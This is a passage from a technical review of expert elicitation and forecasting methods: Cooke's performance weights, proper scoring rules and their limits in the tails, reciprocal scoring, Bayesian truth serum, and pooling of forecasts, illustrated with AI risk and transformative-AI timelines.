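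*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an early comparison evaluated performance weights with the same formula and seed questions used to produce them. Cross-validation addresses the reuse of questions. To address the reuse of the formula, Colson and Cooke cite a different measure, the distance between the median and the truth. Performance-weighted medians were closer to the truth than equal-weighted medians in 74% of 75 million test predictions. This is good evidence about medians, but it doesn't test the tails.

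The newest criticism challenges the assumption that seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that one unexpected event can push many true values into the same bin, so an expert can fail for missing a single surprise. In three studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how one models the dependence. If the 20 questions in the table above counted as 11, the expert with eight misses would score 0.08 instead of 0.006.

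Correcting the score for dependence makes it fairer but doesn't improve the forecasts. In Calleo's simulations, forecasts made with the corrected weights did about as well on new questions as those made with Cooke's original weights, or slightly worse, because the uncorrected score also penalised bad experts more heavily.

Researchers have begun to apply Cooke's weights to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treats several models as a panel and weights them by their answers to seed questions. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when some models were unreliable.

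### IDEA applied to AI misuse

Two papers from December 2025 use IDEA to estimate the risk from AI misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a scenario into factors such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Experts estimate how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on a benchmark, giving a most likely value and a confidence interval.

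In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) elicited estimates from nine cybersecurity experts on one scenario. The experts answered twice, with a facilitated discussion between the rounds. The researchers then fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and pooled random samples from all the distributions. This mixture keeps one expert's extreme values in the final distribution, whereas averaging the experts' limits would pull them inwards.

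The experts differed greatly in how sure they were. Their estimates also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The spread grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the AI systems furthest from those they knew.

The researchers also gave the questions to a simulated panel of language models playing different specialists. The models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Language models' intervals often miss the true value in other tests, so this lower uncertainty is a poor reason to prefer the simulated panel. Nobody can yet say which panel was closer to the truth because, as the methodology paper acknowledges,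 there is little data on harm caused by AI to check such estimates against.

### Seed questions for transformative AI

Cooke's model needs seed questions that resemble the target questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) adds that predictions are better than questions about the past, and that questions from the experts' own field are closer to the target than those from a neighbouring field.

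No seed question resembles the arrival of transformative AI. The closest comparisons, such as the industrial revolution, are too few and too familiar to test experts. Other studies have faced a milder version of this problem. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* also dealt with an unprecedented event, but its facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, the same kind of quantity the experts had to forecast.

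For AI, the best substitutes are short-term questions about the steps a long-term forecast relies on. A panel meeting at the start of 2027 could give quantiles for such questions.

| Seed question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Best score on a named benchmark at the end of 2027 | Pace of AI progress |
| Computing power used for the largest training run disclosed in 2027 | Growth of inputs |
| Price at the end of 2027 of matching today's best model | Gains in efficiency |
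| Time saved by AI in a trial whose results are not yet public | Effect on research and programming |
| Share of firms using AI in the next official survey | Spread through the economy |
| Growth in output per worker in an industry that uses AI heavily | Economic effect |

The answers would be known within months or a couple of years. Asking some of the questions for several dates would also show whether the experts widen their intervals enough as the horizon lengthens. There would be little reason to trust the long-range tail probabilities of a forecaster who did badly on most of the questions, though even one who did well could be wrong about whether better benchmark scores will ever transform an economy.

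A burst of AI progress would also move most of the answers to these questions at once. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, no number of them can count for more than about 15 independent questions. After a burst of progress, forecasters who always expect fast progress would look well calibrated and receive most of the weight, even if they had been lucky. A year of unexpected delays would favour those who expect slow progress. Choosing questions that depend on different factors, such as prices, regulation and adoption, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

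Performance weights can also depend heavily on the choice of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues re-ran a 2018 study of ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, leaving out three of the questions each time. Eight experts received weight in at least one run, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight. Experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so the tails of a forecast could depend on which three questions the analyst dropped. Equal weights avoid this problem, and the seed questions can still give experts feedback before they answer the main question.

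Writing good seed questions also requires expertise that the panel may need. Two international specialists helped write 15 seed questions for *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, so they could not join the panel that answered them.

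## What scoring rules can and cannot reward in the tails

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number that organisers can use to rank or pay forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Authors differ on whether high or low scores are better (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025). The four rules below are penalties, so lower is better.

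### Four proper scoring rules

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *x*)², the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x* (1 or 0). For a forecaster who believes the chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and the remaining term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so honesty is the best policy.

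The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Saying *p* instead of *q* raises the expected penalty by

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the relative entropy that Cooke's model uses to measure calibration. It is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. When the forecast is a whole distribution, the penalty is −ln *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability density at the true value.

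For a 90% interval from *l* to *u*, the interval score is a penalty equal to the width, *u* − *l*, plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. For other intervals, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside. Moving the upper limit one day later adds 1 day to the width but cuts the other part of the penalty by 20 days if the true date is later still. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a later date is above 1 in 20, so the forecaster should stop at the 95% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower limit at the 5% quantile.

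The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a whole distribution. If *F*(*z*) is the stated chance that the true value is at most *z*, the penalty is

∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*x* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where 1{*x* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the true value *x* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. For a date, this adds up the Brier penalties for "Will it happen by *z*?" over every possible *z*. Each of those penalties is lowest on average for an honest answer, so their sum is too. The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast, and for a forecast of a single date it equals the number of years by which the forecast was wrong.

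The CRPS gives the early tail of an arrival date very little weight. The invented forecaster with a median of 2037 puts a 9% chance on arrival within two years and a 9% chance on a wait of more than fifty. If these probabilities are correct, moving all the early probability to the two-year mark worsens the expected CRPS by 1.4 days, while moving all the late probability to the fifty-year mark worsens it by two months. The difference arises because the CRPS adds up errors over time, and the late tail covers many more years. Applying the CRPS to the logarithm of the waiting time would penalize the two mistakes equally and would still be proper.

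### A 1% chance reported as 0.1%

Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier penalty rises by 0.009², or 0.000081. Saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50% costs exactly as much, although few decisions would turn on that error. The logarithmic score treats the two errors very differently. Saying 0.1% instead of 1% costs

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999),

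or about 0.014, which is 87 times the cost of saying 50.9% instead of 50%.

An organiser who cares about small probabilities should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, but it still needs a lot of data. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1% on each of a series of independent questions, and the true probability is 1%. The gap between their total scores is the natural logarithm of the odds by which the results favour one forecaster over the other. It grows by 0.014 per question on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1, a gap of ln 20 or 3.0, takes about 210 questions. For ordinary questions, Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* puts the number needed to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones at around 100.

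Even 210 questions often aren't enough to identify the right forecaster. There is a 12% chance that none of the events happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better under either rule. Under the Brier score, that forecaster also scores better if exactly one event happens, which raises the chance of the wrong result to 38%. The odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the right forecaster only if at least three events happen, which has a 35% chance.

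Few rare events have happened to test forecasts against, and a cleverer scoring rule wouldn't help much. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites a classical theorem by Neyman and Pearson. If one of two forecasts is correct, no test with the same rate of false alarms is more likely to identify it than a test based on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between their logarithmic scores already measures this ratio.

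### Tails that scores cannot tell apart

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can do almost as well as the truth. Let *G* be the true distribution and *F* one with a fatter tail. The forecaster reports a mixture *M*, which gives a small weight *λ* to *F* and the rest to *G*. Write *S*(*A*, *B*) for the expected penalty for reporting *A* when *B* is true. The proof has three steps:

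1. If *M* were true, reporting *M* would be at least as good as reporting *G*, because the score is proper. So *S*(*M*, *M*) ≤ *S*(*G*, *M*).
2. An expected penalty under *M* is the weighted average of the expected penalties under *F* and *G*, which allows both sides to be split in two.
3. If *F* were true, reporting *F* would be at least as good as reporting *M*. Using this and rearranging gives

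*S*(*M*, *G*) − *S*(*G*, *G*) ≤ *λ*/(1 − *λ*) × [*S*(*G*, *F*) − *S*(*F*, *F*)].

The left side is the expected increase in penalty from reporting *M* instead of the truth, and it shrinks to zero as *λ* does. But *M* has a fat tail for any positive *λ*. For example, mixing 0.1% of a Pareto distribution with index 1 into a thin-tailed forecast of losses makes the forecast's average loss infinite, but raises the expected logarithmic penalty by at most about 0.001.

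The forecasts in this proof have tails that are too fat, but the penalty for tails that are too thin can be just as small. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.1, and a forecaster gives the right probabilities for losses up to 1,000 but uses an index of 2 beyond that. The average loss under the forecast is 6.5, while the true average is 11. The expected logarithmic penalty rises by only 0.00011, so it would take about 27,000 recorded losses to favour the true distribution over the forecast at 20 to 1.

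Brehmer and Strokorb also show that some tail quantities, including the tail index and the largest possible value, have no scoring rule that makes the honest answer the single best one. A tiny chance of a much larger maximum greatly changes the honest answer but hardly changes any expected score. Organisers therefore can't reward an honest answer to "What is the latest possible date?" or "What is the worst possible loss?" They can reward an honest 99% quantile by penalising each unit of underestimation 99 times as much as a unit of overestimation. They can also score the average loss beyond that quantile if the forecaster reports both numbers.

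### Judging only the disasters

Evaluators who think rare events carry most of the information may score forecasters only when one happens, which creates what Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, each outcome is a signal plus noise, and outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster sees the signal and reports honestly. A second doesn't see it and always forecasts the overall bell curve. A third, the extremist, sees the signal but shifts every forecast upward by 2.5.

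| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS weighted to values above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall bell curve | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only the largest outcomes count. Selecting cases by outcome amounts to multiplying each penalty by a weight that depends on what happened. The forecaster's best report is then the honest probability curve multiplied by that weight and rescaled to total 100%. If only disasters count, the best report is that disaster is certain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) says forecasters are tempted to exaggerate warnings because nobody checks them while nothing happens, and the forecaster gains a great deal if the disaster comes.

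The mistake also affects forecasters who don't want to exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with unusually high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. The public judges forecasters in much the same way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

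When a burst of AI progress occurs, it is a mistake to credit the forecasters who predicted it without also counting the years in which they predicted a burst and none came. Sceptics who win praise each time a predicted date passes should likewise be judged on the bursts they failed to predict.

The last column of the table shows the threshold-weighted CRPS, a proper way to emphasise the tail. It adds up the Brier penalties only for values above a threshold, but does so for every case, including those in which nothing extreme happened. It therefore penalises false alarms, and the extremist comes last again, but the other two forecasters score almost the same.

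A score restricted to outcomes beyond a threshold is biased when the data contain no such outcomes. The penalty then depends only on how much probability the forecaster put beyond the threshold, so the forecast with the least probability there scores best. In simulations with 100 outcomes from a fat-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that raising the threshold made their tests more likely to rank a bell curve above a forecast that was closer to the truth. No AI accident has yet killed a tenth of humanity, so a score restricted to accidents of that size would favour whoever gave them the lowest probability.

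### Checking calibration in the tail

Since scores can't establish that a tail is right, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing calibration there directly. It checks whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether the outcomes that exceed it do so by as much as the forecasts imply. A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. If forecasts give losses above $1 billion an average probability of 2%, such losses should happen in about 2% of cases. Among those cases, half should exceed the forecast's median for losses above $1 billion, and a tenth should exceed its 90% quantile for such losses.

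Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 European weather stations. They corrected the same weather model once with a thin-tailed curve and once with a curve designed for extremes. The thin-tailed version had a CRPS about 1% better and passed the usual calibration checks, but it gave far too little probability to heavy rain. The other version was much closer in the tail, though it didn't pass every statistical test. Allen and colleagues also prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't remove the limit that Brehmer and Strokorb found.

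*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) goes further by adding a penalty for tail errors to a forecasting model's training objective. Both methods need many extreme outcomes. In the rainfall study, about 0.5% of past measurements had exceeded the highest threshold, which still leaves several hundred cases. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score. Forecasters of AI could therefore use tail calibration only for quantities that resolve often, such as monthly benchmark gains.

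### Prizes, limits and late payments

A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster's reward changes in proportion to the score, but many contests give a prize to whoever scores best. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe there is a 10% chance of some AI milestone this year, and the best score takes the prize. If everyone says 10%, they tie and each gets 1% of the prize. A forecaster who switches to 0% has a 90% chance of winning the whole prize, and one who switches to 100% has a 10% chance, so either does better than by staying at 10%. No one can gain by switching once 90 people say 0% and 10 say 100%, at which point the average forecast is still 10% even though nobody is reporting what they believe.

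The logarithmic penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, so an organiser may accept only answers from 1% to 99%. Forecasters who believe 1% and those who believe 0.01% then give the same answer. Capping the penalty instead is worse, because if the cap equals the penalty for answering 1% when the event happens, anyone who believes the chance is below about 2.7% gets the lowest expected penalty by answering 0%.

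Delay weakens the incentive to think carefully, because $100 paid in 34 years is worth only $19 today to someone who discounts future money at 5% a year. It can also distort forecasts of the arrival date. If the organiser pays when transformative AI arrives, early outcomes count for more than late ones, which is another case of weighting penalties by outcome. The invented forecaster, who gives a 9% chance both to arrival within two years and to a wait of more than fifty, would do best by reporting 15% for the first and 0.5% for the second. Adding interest to late payments would remove the distortion if the interest rate matched the forecaster's discount rate. Asking about a fixed date, such as "by 2040", and always paying on that date would also remove it.

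Extinction is the extreme case, since no forecaster would be alive to collect or pay. Forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, so an answer of 0% always earns the most. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. A milder version of the problem affects any scenario in which AI makes money much less useful, because forecasters care less about their scores there.

### Reciprocal scoring

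Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward forecasts that will resolve too late or never:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate.
2. Members of each group research the question and share what they find with one another.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
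4. The organisers pay forecasters according to how close they came, using the squared distance from that median.

The method relies on forecasters expecting one another to aim for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if they do, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on. But they could also coordinate on other answers. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each choice is stable because anyone who departs from it loses the prize.

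Karger and colleagues show that the first two choices stop being stable if the prize is large enough and everyone knows that at least one member always works hard. They also have to assume that everyone who works hard expects the other hard workers to reach the same answer. A forecaster with a lone tail view expects them to reach a different one. Suppose she believes there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within two years but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If she cares only about the prize, she should say 2%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about being right, and if she weights both motives equally, she should say 11%.

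Karger and colleagues reply that useful private information is rare in large teams. If each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, however, the chance that all of them miss it is 61%. Whoever finds the fact must also persuade about half the group, since the target is the median. The reply is even weaker when everyone has the same facts but disagrees about what they mean, as people often do about AI timelines.

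Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some participants competed to be accurate, some competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and some had no incentive to be accurate. The median forecasts from reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring, and both were more accurate than the medians from people without an incentive.

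The results for whole distributions were slightly worse under reciprocal scoring, but they are weak evidence about tails. The error measure was the sum of the squared distances from a person's five quantiles to the true value, which favours narrow forecasts. If the true temperature is 75°F, someone whose quantiles are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100°F gets a penalty of 1,125, while someone who gives 80°F for every quantile gets 125. Both groups also competed for prizes that only the top five would win, so neither had a strict incentive to report honestly.

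In a second study, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for median effects in 2020, but lower correlations of 0.60 and 0.74 for the 25% and 75% quantiles. Despite this agreement, their median forecast for deaths in 2021 was too low, at about 110,000, when the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

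The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what others would say, so they could still give an unusual forecast of their own. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that participants who predicted others well tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so the pattern may not mean that better forecasters are less worried. Giving more weight to participants who predict others well could therefore bring back the pressure to conform that asking for two answers had removed.

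Supporters of the method compare it with having no feedback at all. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, because feedback on forecasts of existential risk comes too slowly to reward anyone. Karger and colleagues also mention a variant in which forecasters predict what each of several known schools of thought will say. This variant would preserve an unusual view if the organisers recognised it as a school, but not if only one person held it.

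### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different substitute in 2004, which can reward minority answers. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn more the closer their predictions are to the actual shares. The best-paid answers are therefore those that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

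Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers whether the chance of transformative AI within two years is above 5%, and also asks them to predict how many will say yes. If 10 say yes and the average prediction was 5, each "yes" scores ln(10/5), or 0.69, while each "no" scores about −0.05. A minority can thus score higher than the majority. But if only one person says yes and the average prediction was 3, that person scores −1.1.

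This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher worried about early arrival will expect more colleagues to be worried than an unworried researcher would, so she will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. This works only if there are many respondents, the others answer honestly, and everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen. A researcher who knows that nobody else shares her view has no reason to expect it to be surprisingly common, so the method can still reward her for hiding it.

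Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognised various items. Karger and colleagues also cite a large study by Frank and others (2017), which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. These results may not carry over to forecasts of rare events decades away, because forecasters have to construct those probabilities, whereas recognising an item is a private fact that respondents know with near certainty.

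## Combining several forecasters' distributions without losing the tails

Organisations that question several forecasters usually publish one combined distribution. The method of combining the forecasts hardly matters when forecasters broadly agree, but forecasters of transformative AI disagree by decades, so the choice of method can determine whether early arrival gets a large probability or almost none.

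### The methods

Let *Fᵢ*(*x*) be the chance that forecaster *i* gives to arrival by date *x*, and let *n* be the number of forecasters. The linear pool averages these chances for each date:

*F*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Fᵢ*(*x*).

Quantile averaging averages dates instead of probabilities. If *Qᵢ*(*p*) is forecaster *i*'s *p* quantile, the combined quantile is

*Q*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Qᵢ*(*p*).

The combined 5% quantile, for example, is the average of the forecasters' 5% quantiles. Performance weights can replace the equal weights in either formula.

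The median takes the middle probability for each date. With an odd number of forecasters, taking the middle date for each probability gives the same curve. Trimming is a compromise between the median and the linear pool. In one version, the organiser drops the highest and lowest probabilities for each date and averages the rest.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' probability densities *fᵢ*(*x*):

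*f*(*x*) = *c* × Π *fᵢ*(*x*)^(1/*n*),

where Π stands for a product and the constant *c* makes the total probability 100%. For a yes-or-no question, this rule becomes the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the combined odds are

*p*/(1 − *p*) = Π (*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*))^(1/*n*).

Applying this formula to "Will it arrive by *x*?" for every date *x* gives another complete distribution.

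### Two experts twenty years apart

Expert A's forecast for transformative AI is a bell curve centred on the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Expert B's is centred on the start of 2050, with a standard deviation of 5 years.

| Method | Median | 90% interval | Arrival before 2032 | Arrival after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2036 | 2027–2056 | 42% | 25% |
| Quantile averaging | 2040 | 2034–2046 | 1% | 0.2% |
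| Logarithmic pool | 2033 | 2028–2037 | 39% | under one in a billion |
| Geometric mean of odds, date by date | 2036 | 2033–2038 | 3% | under one in a billion |

Quantile averaging gives a 90% interval that excludes both experts' medians. It also puts 67% of the probability between 2034 and 2042, where A puts 2% and B puts 5%. Cooke and colleagues give a starker example, in which one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their limits gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and overlaps neither.

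The linear pool and quantile averaging both give a mean of 2040 here, but the linear pool's standard deviation is 10.7 years and quantile averaging's is 3.5. The linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, or (2² + 5²)/2 + 10² = 114.5. Quantile averaging just averages the two standard deviations, 2 and 5, however far apart the experts' means are. If B's forecast centred on 2100 instead, the 90% interval from quantile averaging would run from 2059 to 2071. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the combined variance is at most the average of the experts' variances under quantile averaging and at least that average under the linear pool.

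The logarithmic pool stays close to A because A's curve is narrower. It therefore gives the most confident expert the most influence, which is a poor rule if that expert is also the most overprecise.

The median of the experts' probabilities can differ from the average only when there are at least three experts. If expert C's curve centres on 2040 with a standard deviation of 4 years, C has the middle probability for every date that matters, so the median is C's forecast, which gives a 2% chance of arrival before 2032. The linear pool of all three gives 29%.

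### Fat tails

The methods rank differently when the experts disagree about how fat the tail is. Two experts use Pareto distributions to forecast the loss from an AI accident. The first uses a tail index of 1.1 and the second uses 3, which gives a thinner tail. The last row of the table adds a third expert, who agrees with the second.

| Method | Tail index | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Average loss |
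|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.1 | 0.025% | 6.3 |
| Quantile averaging | 1.1 | 0.024% | 6.3 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.05 | 0.00007% | 2.0 |
| Median of three experts | 3 | 0.0000001% | 1.5 |

If two equally weighted experts put the chance of a loss above *x* at *x*^(−1.1) and *x*^(−3), the linear pool gives half the sum. The second term soon becomes negligible, so the pool keeps the fatter tail at half its original height. Quantile averaging also keeps it, because the first expert's much larger losses dominate the average at extreme quantiles. The logarithmic pool averages the two tail indices, 1.1 and 3. If the second expert used a bell curve instead, the logarithmic pool would have no fat tail. With three experts, the median would keep the fatter tail if two of them held it.

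Quantile averaging can erase a disagreement about when something will happen yet preserve one expert's very large values, even absurd ones. AI Impacts reports that researchers in a 2023 survey estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 40 years, and the average was about 508,000.

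### One extreme answer

If two experts give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to √(99 × 9), or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1.0%. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%.

AI Impacts finds the geometric mean's stronger reaction to extreme answers appealing in theory, since 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten, but only if those answers can be taken at face value. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool when two experts give 1% and 10%. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the event's chance is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when an extreme answer reflects evidence that the other expert lacks.

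Alpert and Raiffa's results are a reason for caution about extreme answers, since an expert's 0.1% may reflect overprecision as much as knowledge. A rule for combining forecasts that gives such answers extra influence will tend to remove tail probability that should stay.

A single zero also forces the geometric mean of odds to zero. If nine experts say 10% and one says 0%, the linear pool gives 9% and the geometric mean gives 0%. AI Impacts could not apply the method directly to the 2023 survey because, for nearly every year, many of the curves it fitted to the answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. An analyst can raise answers below a floor to that floor and lower answers above a ceiling to that ceiling, but the result then depends largely on the limits chosen. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean came out close to the linear pool.

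### Why linear pools are too wide, and when that helps

Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the equivalent for yes-or-no questions. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended Hora's result to any number of forecasters and showed that the pool is always too wide.

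Their proof uses the same measure as Eyting and Schmidt's experiment, the share of a forecaster's probability that lies below the true value. For a calibrated forecaster, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across forecasts. The linear pool's share is the average of the forecasters' shares, so it varies less than they do unless they always move together. The true value therefore falls in the pool's tails less often than the pool's probabilities imply.

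For example, suppose the date of transformative AI depends on the sum of a research delay and a construction delay, which are independent and equally variable. One expert knows the research delay and the other the construction delay, and each uses a bell curve of the right width for the delay they don't know. Each expert's 90% intervals then contain the truth 90% of the time, but the linear pool's 90% intervals contain it 99% of the time.

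Overprecise experts change the result. The table shows what happens when both experts make their curves too narrow.

| Hit rate of each expert's 90% intervals | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 63% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 83% | 66% |

The linear pool's extra width exactly offsets the experts' overprecision in the second row and offsets most of it in the third. Gneiting and Ranjan give this as one reason linear pools succeed in practice, where the individual forecasts are often too narrow. Widening each expert's intervals from a 63% to a 90% hit rate before pooling would overshoot, giving the pooled intervals a 99% hit rate.

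This benefit depends on the experts making different mistakes. If both knew the research delay and misjudged the construction delay in the same way, their curves would be identical and pooling would add no width. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* makes the same distinction. The linear pool tends towards underconfidence as forecasters' means spread out, and the paper recommends trimming the outer forecasts when this happens. If the forecasters are overconfident and similar, the pool stays overconfident, and the paper recommends trimming the moderate forecasts to widen it.

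AI forecasters fit neither case neatly. Their dates differ by decades, which makes a linear pool wide, but they can still all underestimate the pace of progress. A wide pool also puts little probability beyond the range its members considered. The linear pool of A and B gives arrival after 2080 less than one chance in a billion, because B's curve gives it almost none. If B should have used a standard deviation of 12 years instead of 5, the pool should give that outcome about 0.3%.

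When past results are available, an organiser can correct the pool's width directly. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool passes each pooled probability through a two-parameter curve, which can make the distribution wider or narrower. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes this method for forecasts of when a weather event will happen, which have the same form as forecasts of an arrival date. But the parameters have to be estimated from past events, and there are none for transformative AI.

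### Tests on economists, expert panels and epidemics

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compares the two methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities (the linear pool), both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow.

Cooke found the opposite in the 49 studies of expert panels that he and his colleagues had used to test performance weights. The equal-weight linear pool had a calibration score below 0.05 in 2 studies, about as many as chance would produce. Quantile averaging scored below 0.05 in 28 studies, and below 0.001 in 15 of those. It scored about twice as high for informativeness, but much of that precision was false.

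How badly quantile averaging would fail was hard to predict. In a study of oil markets, the linear pool had a calibration score of 0.88 and quantile averaging had a score of about two in ten billion. In another study where some experts' intervals did not overlap, quantile averaging scored a respectable 0.45. The difference depended on where the true values fell, which nobody can know when combining forecasts. These studies used 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so they don't show how either method performs further into the tails.

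Linear pools also gave better central estimates. Across the same studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times the error of the linear pool's median. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the linear pool's median was close to the true figure of 200.

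Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, attributes such results to the fat tails of experts' errors. A few enormous misses can dominate an average of point forecasts, so adding experts makes it worse, whereas adding experts who supply probability distributions improves calibration. A panel on AI should therefore collect distributions even if its sponsor wants only one date.

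In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) tested the methods on forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 deaths, made one to four weeks ahead. Quantile averaging was 5.5% more accurate than the linear pool for the national total. Across all 52 national and state series, it was 5.0% less accurate on average, though it did better at the highest quantiles. The median was 1.9% more accurate than the linear pool, and a linear pool without the outermost forecasts was 2.8% more accurate than the full linear pool.

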